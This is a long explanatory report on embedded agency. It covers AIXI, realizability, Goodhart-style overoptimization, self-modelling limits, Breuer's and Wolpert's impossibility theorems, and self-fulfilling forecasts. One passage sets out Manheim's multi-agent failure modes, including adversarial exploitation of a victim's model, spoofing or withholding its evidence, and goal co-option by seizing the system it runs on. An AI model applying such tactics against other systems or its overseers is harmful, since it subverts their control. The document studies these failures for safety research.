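# Embedded agents, inexact world models and multi-agent overoptimization

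## What are an embedded agent and overoptimization?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. Every real agent is embedded, since brains and computers are made of the same matter as the things around them. Most mathematical theories of rational choice nevertheless describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

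An embedded agent has to predict the world with a simplified model, because it is smaller than the world and its predictions are themselves events there. An agent outside the world could in principle hold a complete description of it. Relying on a simplified model can lead to overoptimization, in which the agent pushes a measurable proxy for its goal so far that the proxy no longer reflects the goal. When several agents share a world, each must also predict the others, and one agent's errors can cause losses for another.

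### Alexei and Emmy

The usual way of contrasting the two kinds of agent comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of what a theory of embedded agents would have to explain. According to the *Embedded Agency* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, the survey was first released in 2018 and substantially revised in August 2020.

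Their dualistic agent is Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game is on the screen, but he can always work out how a given game would respond to given button presses. He also doesn't have to think about himself, because his brain is not part of the game and nothing in the game can alter it.

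Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the world she acts on. She has no function that lets her test each possible action and compare the results. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and she will make only one of the choices she is comparing. Because she is smaller than her world, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can also try to improve herself, which may succeed or make things worse, and processes she starts in her own mind may work against her.

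Demski and Garrabrant draw from this four features of embedded agents, which

- have no well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The four features overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, in which case it is unclear where the agent's own output ends. This report is about the second feature, that the agent is smaller than the world, and the self-reference that comes with it, since a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. The other features raise their own problems, such as how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor, and are discussed only where they affect prediction.

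### World models and realizability

In this report, a world model is whatever an agent uses internally to predict what will happen, including the consequences of its own actions. AI researchers currently use the term for other things too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists video generators that respond to actions and platforms that produce interactive environments, which may help to train an agent without being part of one. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) draws a more relevant distinction between models of the environment, models of the agent, and models of the two together. Emmy would need the joint kind, which is inspired by embedded agency.

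Suppose a commuter wants to know how often the bridge on her way to work jams. She considers two possibilities, that it jams with a probability of 10 per cent each day or 50 per cent, in either case independently of other days. These two make up her hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which she gives some probability. Her prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis at the start, say one half. Every morning she revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what she has just seen, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Three jams in a row have probability 0.125 under the 50 per cent hypothesis and 0.001 under the 10 per cent hypothesis, so after three jams she is more than 99 per cent sure that the 50 per cent hypothesis is correct.

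Realizability is the assumption that the true world is in the agent's hypothesis class. If the bridge does jam on half of all days, the assumption holds and the commuter will come to believe the truth. If it instead jams on three days in ten, both of her hypotheses are false, and she will not discover this by applying Bayes' rule. Over the months she will become nearly certain that the bridge jams on half of all days, because that hypothesis fits her observations better than the other one does.

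Demski and Garrabrant remark that theorists mostly assume realizability because it is convenient. The assumption seems harmless enough for a dualistic agent, since one can always make the hypothesis class larger, but it is doubtful for an embedded agent. The traffic on the bridge includes the commuter's own car and those of other drivers, many of whom also forecast the traffic. A completely accurate hypothesis would have to cover their forecasts and hers.

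### AIXI, the ideal dualistic agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter enlarged the hypothesis class about as far as the theory of computation allows, and the result is an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes its construction informally. If an agent knew the probabilities that govern its environment, it could follow decision theory by looking ahead over the possible futures and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI does not know these probabilities, so in place of the true environment it uses a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate. Simpler environments get higher weights, and AIXI discards no hypothesis that is still consistent with what it has observed. As observations come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule, just as the commuter's did.

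AIXI is still a standard point of reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the mixture AIXI's "world model" and notes that AIXI, by definition, gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. That measure is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no program could work out exactly what it would do, however long the program ran. Programmers can only approximate it. Hutter reports that one approximation learned Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand. The environments in AIXI's hypothesis class, by contrast, are computable. (Strictly, the class also includes some environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, but this doesn't affect the argument here.) AIXI is therefore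 computationally more powerful than any environment it can consider, which makes it dualistic in Demski and Garrabrant's sense.

Hutter himself accepts the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and make the same comparison with a person playing a video game. In his 2012 overview, Hutter describes an agent as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the agent interacts with it.

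Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI does well by being much bigger than its world. They don't object that nobody can run it, which would be a weak objection, because they agree that theorists learn a good deal from machines nobody could build. An explanation of success that depends on AIXI's size advantage may carry over to agents that approximate AIXI, but it leaves out problems that arise only for agents without that advantage.

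### Goals, metrics and overoptimization

Incomplete knowledge also affects what an agent aims at. The goal is what the agent is meant to achieve. Because the agent cannot observe or compute the goal, it optimizes a measurable substitute, called the metric. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, and it measures test scores. For a while, good teaching raises both. But training pupils in test-taking technique raises scores more than it improves learning, and a teacher who alters the grades raises the metric without improving learning at all.

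Overoptimization is optimizing a metric so hard that it stops tracking the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes it as the point where further optimizing a metric that was useful for improving a system becomes useless or harmful. It is also commonly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Later writers applied the phrase to so many cases that its meaning became unclear, so Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the cases by mechanism.

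In the version given by Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, four forms need only a single agent:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for noise.
- Extremal, through model insufficiency: the agent's approximate model omits factors that come to dominate the system's behaviour after optimization.
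- Extremal, through regime change: optimization creates conditions, absent from earlier observations, under which the system follows a different rule.
- Causal: the agent has the causes wrong, and its own intervention breaks the connection on which its model relied.

Garrabrant illustrated the general idea using height as a metric for basketball skill, and *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a post by Manheim, repeats his examples. In the regressional example, height helps, but the best player of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than he did. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so at that extreme the usual relation between height and skill no longer holds. Someone who notices the correlation and takes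 up basketball to grow taller makes the causal error.

Manheim describes the causal form as a mistake in the agent's model. Manheim and Garrabrant's earlier account is broader and more revealing for embedded agents, because it includes cases where the agent understood the old relationship correctly and then changed it by acting. For example, a developer who puts enough windmills in a windy place slows the wind there. The developer's records of past wind speeds were correct, but they described the place before the windmills.

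### How the two subjects came together

Manheim and Garrabrant also described an adversarial category, in which another agent with different goals causes the collapse. They discussed it mainly as a problem between a regulator and those it regulates, and noted that there was more to explore. Manheim's post continued that work and proposed five ways in which several agents can ruin each other's optimization, though he was unsure whether the list was complete.

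In November 2018, shortly after Demski and Garrabrant released their survey, Manheim published a second short post that tied the list to embedded agency, using poker as an example. Poker players are not embedded in the full sense, because cards and bets pass through fixed channels and the rules give no player access to anyone's brain. But to play well, each player has to model how the others decide, and their decisions depend in part on how they model that player. A full model of the opponents would therefore include their models of the player and their models of the player's model of them. Manheim concluded that agents who must model each other face some of the same difficulties as embedded agents, even if none of them can modify itself.

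Players have to simplify long before they reach the end of this regress. By the count in Manheim's paper, a two-player hand of Texas Hold'em without betting can play out in about 2.8 trillion ways, and a third player multiplies that by roughly a thousand. Betting is harder still to model, because every bet reveals something about a player's cards and may be meant to mislead. Each player therefore optimizes with a simplified model, which is the condition under which the single-agent failures occur. Other agents make this worse because they can push an agent, by accident or on purpose, into situations where its model fails.

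The post argues by analogy and offers no proof, but AIXI provides an exact example of what Manheim had in mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI agent whose environment contains another AIXI agent. The two need only exchange signals through clean channels, and neither has to alter itself. But AIXI's hypothesis class contains no environment as hard to compute as AIXI, so the presence of a second AIXI agent is enough to make realizability fail, because the world each agent faces is missing from its class.

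Manheim complained that game theory, the standard mathematics of strategic interaction, avoids the difficulty by assuming that players are ideally rational and know each other's objectives. Agents with small models can count on neither. The complaint is strong when the harm comes from ignorance, but weaker when agents knowingly harm each other. Fishers who know exactly what overfishing will do may still overfish, because each keeps his own catch but shares the loss with the others, and ordinary game theory explains this quite well.

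Manheim defines a multi-agent overoptimization failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some settings behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The harm need not be intentional, and the system as a whole need not break down. The commuter would suffer such a failure if she trusted a forecast that had worked well for a year and drove onto the bridge at half past seven on the morning when a thousand other drivers began to rely on the same forecast.

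Manheim distinguishes five failure modes. In accidental steering, agents together move a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash. In adversarial optimization (called "adversarial misalignment" in the paper's abstract), an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent falsifies or withholds the evidence the victim learns from. In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of the system the victim runs on or relies on. Goal co-option is the mode closest to embeddedness, because an opponent could not break into an agent that stood outside the world. Manheim noted in his second post that fixed channels give less protection in practice than in theory, because programmers keep building interfaces so powerful that an outsider can run programs through them.

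## Can an agent store an exact model of a world that contains it?

According to *Embedded Agency*, Emmy cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her world because she is smaller than it. Some exact models are too big for her, but others are not, and a simple count shows which ones fit.

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and a world that takes N bits to describe has 2ᴺ. To model the state of the world exactly, an agent needs a different memory state for each world state, because it cannot tell apart two world states that produce the same memory state. If N is larger than n, the agent has too few memory states.

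Suppose the world has three bits, and two of them are the agent's memory. The world then has eight possible states and the memory has four, so each memory state goes with two world states, which differ only in the bit outside the agent. Ten more bits outside the agent would raise that number from two to 2,048. A bigger memory doesn't solve the problem as long as anything remains outside the agent. With 1,000 bits of memory in a world of 1,001 bits, each memory state still goes with two world states.

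*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from physics. Any physical agent has a finite memory, processes information at a finite rate and receives it through a channel of finite capacity, so it "cannot maintain a bijection [a one-to-one pairing] with the world". This conclusion also depends on the agent being only one part of the world it models, since Alexei could have a finite memory and still hold a small video game in his head.

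The count also assumes that the bits can vary independently. Suppose the laws of the three-bit world always keep the outside bit equal to the first bit of the agent's memory. Then only four of the eight states can occur, and the agent's memory alone determines which one is actual. So the counting argument rules out a memory that could match every conceivable state of the world, but not an exact model of a world in which most of those states never occur.

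### Modelling oneself

The size argument also applies to the part of the model that describes the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that in a fully detailed model, this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

If an agent consists of eight bits and uses five of them to describe itself, those five bits have 32 possible states while the whole agent has 256, so each description fits eight states of the agent on average. If the agent used all eight bits, its record of itself would be complete, but only because any memory is trivially a record of itself, and it would have no bits left to describe anything else.

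In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, the instalment of the survey that deals with this problem, Manheim gave a reason why an agent should want such a detailed model. He cited the Conant–Ashby theorem from cybernetics, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He inferred that an agent whose model does not match the world part for part will choose worse actions than it could have.

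An agent can act well without an exact model of its world. A thermostat can keep a room at the right temperature with two settings, on and off, although the air in the room has an astronomical number of states. It only has to distinguish the states in which the room needs heating from those in which it doesn't. Similarly, the agent in the three-bit world loses nothing by ignoring the outside bit if the same action is best either way. But if the bit determines which of two actions is best, and the agent has no information about it, the agent will choose wrongly about half the time.

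### Laws, states and consequences

Some readers doubted that storing an exact model is impossible. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* asked what assumptions lay behind the claim. Another pointed out that no method can compress every file, but people compress files every day because real data have a lot of structure. A world might have structure too. If it consisted of a million bits that alternated between 0 and 1, an agent could describe it exactly in one line.

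Computer scientists measure this kind of regularity by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there aren't enough shorter strings to serve as descriptions. No method can shorten more than one in a thousand of the strings of a given length by over ten bits. An agent therefore could not rely on compression in a typical random world, but might in a regular one.

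One example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has an endless grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Those rules fit in a sentence, yet patterns on the grid can work as general-purpose computers. An agent that was a pattern on the grid could store the rules in full.

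"Exact model" can therefore mean at least three things. An agent might know exactly

- the laws, meaning the rules by which the world changes from one moment to the next;
- the present state, meaning the condition of every part of the world now, including the agent;
- the consequences, meaning what the laws and the present state will lead to, in time to use the answer.

The counting argument rules out exact knowledge of the present state, unless the world is so regular that most states never occur. It also rules out a forecast of the complete future state, which would take up as much memory as the present one. It does not rule out exact knowledge of the laws, which can be short, or a forecast of a single fact, such as whether one cell will be live a hundred steps from now.

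Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They note that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. If the world is deterministic, its laws and starting point fix its present state, so the agent has a short, exact description of the present, namely "whatever these laws produce from this start after so many steps". The difficulty is in unpacking that description, because the result would not fit in the agent's memory and the calculation might take longer than the world took to reach that state.

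### Programs that contain their own description

Exact laws might still seem out of reach for a different reason. If the world runs on rules and the agent is a program within it, a complete account of how the world works would include the agent's program, so the agent would have to contain its own full text. An obvious attempt is a program that prints a quotation of itself, but the program would always be longer than the text it quotes, and adding the missing part to the quotation would lengthen the program again.

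Programmers have a way round this, called a quine after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words describe the unquoted words. They don't need a further quotation to describe them, because the reader produces the second copy by repeating text that is already there. The whole text is about twice as long as its unquoted part, whereas the naive attempt would have been infinitely long.

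Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes the trick. For any computable procedure f that takes a program's text and a further input x, there is a program p such that p(x) = f(p, x) for every x. So anything a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own. For example, if f counts the characters in a program's text, p reports its own length.

A quine is consistent with the counting argument, which concerns a memory that has to match any of a large number of states. A quine only reproduces one fixed text. As it runs, its working memory changes, holding the half-finished copy and a note of how far it has got, and the printed text contains none of this. A program can therefore have an exact description of its own rules without an exact record of its present state.

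The physicist David Wolpert applies the theorem to entire universes in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025). He assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, which Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) explains as the claim that a standard computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process we can observe. Under this assumption, he proves that we might be in a simulation on a computer that we are running. There would then be two identical instances of us.

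*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) is more sceptical of exact simulation. An accurate simulation of a universe would contain intelligent species who build their own simulations, which leads to a hierarchy of simulations. The recursion theorem removes the apparent paradox in such a hierarchy, but not the need for memory and time to run it. The theorem's programs have unlimited amounts of both, which the agents discussed here lack. Wolpert also derives impossibility results about simulation and self-simulation from Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

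### Self-reference and realizability

A commenter in a later forum discussion used quines to argue that self-reference does not by itself put the true world outside an agent's hypothesis class. Suppose the agent is a program A, and a shorter program A′ always behaves exactly as A does. If the world is a program W(A′) that contains A′, then A can store the full text of W(A′), which makes A's own text longer than the world's.

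For example, a robot might have a long program that studies a map of a maze, performs an elaborate calculation and always turns left. The very short program "turn left" behaves the same way. The robot's map can be accurate if it shows the maze and, at the robot's position, something that turns left. The robot doesn't need to know at the start that this thing is equivalent to itself, but it would have to work that out to see what follows from its own choice.

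The commenter is right, I think it is fair to conclude, about programs.

Even if no shorter program behaves as A does, A can reconstruct its own text, as a quine does, and insert it into its description of the world. But in the argument, a model is exact if it gets the behaviour right. W(A′) doesn't record the contents of A's memory, so the argument doesn't remove the limit on knowing the present state.

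Realizability can still fail for other reasons. AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out a second AIXI because AIXI is uncomputable. Accurate prediction can also be impossible in a world that reacts to predictions. Even when the true world is in the class, a Bayesian agent has to spend time running each hypothesis to find out what it predicts.

### Why an agent cannot outrun itself

A machine can't learn its own future by simulating itself step by step, because each simulated step takes at least one real step and usually several. If each takes ten, then after 1,000 real steps the machine has simulated only its first 100.

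To get the result sooner, the machine needs a shortcut that avoids going through all the steps. Such shortcuts exist for some machines. For example, a twelve-hour clock moves so regularly that a short calculation shows where its hands will be in 1,000 hours, which is four hours ahead of where they are now.

No shortcut works for every program, however. Suppose one always found a program's result in half the steps the program would take. The shortcut is itself a program, so it could be used to speed itself up, cutting the time to a quarter, then to an eighth. After ten rounds, a computation of a million steps would take fewer than a thousand, and further rounds would leave too little time even to read the program. The rigorous proof instead uses a program that obtains a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. A machine may therefore be able to predict particular facts about itself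 early, but it has no general method for doing so.

Forecasting is harder still when the agent does not know the full present state. In the Game of Life, a cell's state one step ahead depends on a block of nine cells, the cell and its eight neighbours. Two steps ahead, it depends on a block of 25. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that forecasts further ahead depend on ever larger surroundings. A hundred steps ahead, the block is 201 cells on each side, or 40,401 cells. An agent that knew the rules perfectly could still get a cell wrong because of one distant cell it had not observed.

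### Infinite worlds and Breuer's theorem

In the examples so far, the agent has had a finite memory. One reader of the survey objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can represent the whole in perfect detail. Another reader replied that this requires infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but each whole number can be paired with its double, so the two sets are the same size.

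The objection is mathematically correct, but it applies only to an infinite agent. A finite agent in an infinite world is worse off than one in a finite world, because at least one of its memory states must represent infinitely many states of the world.

In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof does not rely on counting, so it applies to infinite systems too. It holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop.

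The proof assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, in the sense that at least two different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. It also assumes that a reading can indicate a state of the whole only if the observer would have that reading in that state. To identify two states of the whole that leave it in the same state, the observer would need a different reading for each. But a reading is a physical condition of the observer, and that condition is the same in both, so the observer cannot identify both.

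In the three-bit world, the theorem applies when all eight states are possible, because the outside bit can change while the agent stays the same. It doesn't apply if the laws tie the outside bit to the agent's memory, since the agent is then different in every possible state. It also doesn't apply to a fractal world in which the miniature always determines the rest. The theorem covers only present states, because a record of yesterday need not be consistent with the observer's condition today.

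Breuer draws the corollary that, in quantum mechanics, an observer cannot measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) correlations, which can occur between two separated systems, between itself and an outside system. He also considers what the theorem means for physical theories that claim to be universally valid, since such a theory has to cover whoever is testing it.

### The big world hypothesis

Breuer's theorem would apply to an agent that knew everything about the world except one bit. Real agents know far less, and in 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed that this will remain so. Their big world hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision-making problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed had presented the idea a year earlier in a talk at Amii, and the summary in *AI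 Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) adds that such an agent cannot represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions.

The hypothesis is an empirical claim about many problems, and Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers may not overturn it. One of their arguments bears directly on embedded agents. More computing power also allows people to deploy more complex agents, which make the world harder to simulate because a simulation has to include them.

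*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). According to the thesis, if that hypothesis holds, learned simulators are likely to converge on the underlying function that generates reality, and an agent trained in them should be able to act in the real world without further practice. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a simulator that had converged on that function would have the laws right, but an agent trained in it would still not know the present state of the world or have time to calculate every consequence.

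Earlier researchers represented a big world by explicitly limiting an agent's memory, computation or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent's embeddedness. Their environment is an infinite system that can run any program, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite machine running inside this system. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so an agent of any finite size has patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. Under the condition they study, the agent still has well-defined inputs and outputs, so the formalism captures its small size better than its lack of a clear boundary.

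They also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It is the algorithmic complexity of the agent's future behaviour, minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

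No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with a measure based on the agent's own prediction errors. They prove that an agent maximizing this measure is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result depends heavily on the choice of goal, because the measure compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The proof therefore doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as winning at chess, must keep learning forever.

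Their experiment tested agents that observed only their own actions. Such an agent controls everything it sees, but it must still predict the results of its own learning. Agents built on deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and did better with more capacity, especially more layers. Agents built on a common type of nonlinear network collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Because the test was synthetic and had no outside world, it is evidence about these learning algorithms, not about the size of real environments.

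In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the two researchers put their hypothesis more strongly, saying that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep updating their approximations. A small agent may still do nearly as well as a large one. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh pair the hypothesis with a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) about a simple agent that learns by trial and error in a complex environment. The theorem bounds how far this agent can fall short of the best unbounded agent, and the bound depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity.

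## Can a prediction be right when the world reacts to it?

An agent whose memory is too small for an exact model could, in principle, get more memory. A second obstacle would remain, because the agent's model is part of the world and other things in the world can react to it. As *Embedded Agency* puts it, "different maps create different worlds".

The survey's example is a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Suppose the road can pass either north or south of a hill. The builders will take whichever route the map doesn't show, so no map can be accurate. Having more possible routes would not help, because the builders only need to avoid the one on the map.

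The mapmaker can't publish an accurate map where the builders will see it before they start work, even if she knows their rule perfectly and the map and the road can each be described with one bit. Once she has decided what to publish, she can predict exactly where the road will go, and so can a colleague who sees the published map and keeps quiet.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, who applied the recursion theorem to simulated universes, had earlier proved a general result of this kind. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, traces the limits he found to one property of any device that predicts, observes or remembers, which is that it belongs to the universe it draws conclusions about. A simpler version appears in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. It starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe,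 all consistent with the laws of physics. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives, for each history u, the way the device is set up, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ be any feature of a history that can take at least two values, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is it γ?". Formally, for every γ there is a setup x such that in all histories u with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

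Wolpert gives a tiny example with three possible histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Feature Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes (1) | 1 |
| b | 2 | no (−1) | 1 |
| c | 1 | no (−1) | 2 |

To find out whether Γ is 1, a user chooses setup 1. The history is then either a, where the device correctly answers yes, or c, where it correctly answers no. To find out whether Γ is 2, the user chooses setup 2. The only history with that setup is b, where the device correctly answers no. So the device infers Γ. The definition accepts even answers that are right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because they apply even to devices that meet only this low standard.

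The simplest of these results is that no device can infer the negation of its own conclusion. If a device with conclusion Y could infer −Y, it would need a setup for the question "Is −Y equal to 1?", which amounts to "Will you answer no?" To answer correctly, Y would have to equal −Y in every history with that setup. At least one such history exists, and Y is always 1 or −1, so this is impossible.

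Wolpert directs this result at the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If the intellect is inside the universe, there is at least one fact about the future that it cannot be sure of predicting. The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power, and it holds in a universe with finitely many states. It would also hold if someone put the correct answer into the device's program beforehand, because the proof concerns the conclusion the device finally reaches. Adding more intellects to cover the first one's gap would not help, because the whole team would count as one device with a gap of its own.

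The device fails because its answer changes the fact it was asked about. The proof doesn't require the device to contain a description of itself. A quine can contain its own complete text without contradiction, because printing the text doesn't change it.

Wolpert also proves that, of two distinguishable devices, at most one can infer the other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

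Suppose Bob and Alice could each guarantee a correct answer about the other. Bob would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice answering yes?", so with it his answer would always match hers. Alice would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob answering no?", so with it her answer would always be the opposite of his. Because Bob and Alice are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

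The theorem allows Bob to infer Alice as long as Alice does not infer Bob. It also allows two devices to infer each other if their setups are linked so that the conflicting questions cannot come up together. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

Agents can still predict each other well, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee of correct answers to every question in every possible history. It doesn't limit how often two agents can be right. Suppose Bob and Alice each get a separate coin toss that decides whether they are asked "Is the other answering yes?" or "Is the other answering no?" Both can be right if their questions match, but exactly one is right if the questions differ, whatever they answer. They can therefore get three in four answers right on average, even if neither hears the other's question. To do this,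 both say yes to the first question, while Bob always says yes to the second and Alice always says no. Wolpert also extends the theory to probabilities, with a bound on the product of two devices' chances of error that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

### Outguessing a predictor

Philosophers had argued about similar cases long before. Karl Popper claimed in 1950 that even a machine governed entirely by classical physics could not predict all of its own future states. Michael Scriven then made a claim about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Lewis and Richardson (1966) summarize it in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*: there is a possible kind of situation in which nobody could predict, even in principle, what a person or a suitable robot will do. The claim does not depend on chance in physics, or on any limit to what the predictor knows or can calculate.

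Here, unlike in the road map case, the predictor can keep the prediction secret. But secrecy protects the prediction only if the person cannot work it out himself. If he has the same data, knowledge of the laws and ability to calculate as the predictor, and wants to avoid doing what the predictor expects, he can work out the prediction and do something else.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument assumes both sides have time to finish. The predictor has to work through the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to work through the predictor's. Suppose each needs ten more steps than the other takes. If the avoider takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,010, but then the avoider needs 1,020. Either could win if given enough time, but no pair of step counts gives both of them enough.

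I find the reply convincing. It replaces an impossibility with a contest that the side with more computing power wins. If the predictor can run a million steps and the avoider only a thousand, the avoider can't escape prediction just by wanting to. This fits Wolpert's theorem, which allows inference in one direction but not in both. It also explains why the problem seems remote to a dualistic agent, which always has more computing power than anything it predicts.

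### Forecasts that come true after publication

Most of the world doesn't defy every prediction the way the road builders defy every map. Drivers who hear that a bridge will probably jam may take another route, and a forecaster who knows how many will do so can allow for it. Wolpert himself rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it. He points out that engineers who design adaptive control systems deal with such effects.

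The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, gave formal replies (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

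Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p that the bridge will jam, and the bridge then jams with probability f(p) because of how drivers respond to the announcement. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the probability of a jam only slightly.

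The proof is short for a single probability. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that the difference is zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive, so f(p) = p for that p.

For example, let f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the service announces that there is no risk, the bridge jams on 90 per cent of days. If it announces that a jam is certain, so many drivers stay away that the bridge jams on only 30 per cent of days. The fixed point satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625. If the service announces a 56.25 per cent risk, the bridge will jam on 56.25 per cent of days.

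A service that didn't know f could try to correct itself by announcing the rate its last forecast produced. Starting from 90 per cent, it would announce 36 per cent, then 68.4, then about 49, 60.6 and 53.6. Each forecast is on the opposite side of the fixed point from the one before and only 60 per cent as far away, so the forecasts converge on it.

The forecasts would not settle at the fixed point if drivers reacted twice as strongly. Let f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The fixed point is still 50 per cent, but each correction now overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix. A service that started at 60 per cent would announce 38, 64.4 and 32.7 per cent, and eventually alternate between 0 and 100. A correct forecast can therefore exist even if the forecaster does not find it by trial and error.

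### Responses that jump

Continuity fails when people act on a threshold. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, and the bridge is then sure to jam. At 50 per cent or above they all stay away, and it never jams. Then f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise. Only 0 and 1 could be fixed points, since f takes no other values, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. No definite forecast is correct, and a service that kept revising its forecast to match the result would alternate between 0 and 100 per cent forever.

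Randomizing the response at the jump restores a fixed point. If a forecast of exactly 50 per cent leaves drivers undecided and the bridge jams with probability one half, then f(1/2) = 1/2 and the forecast is correct.

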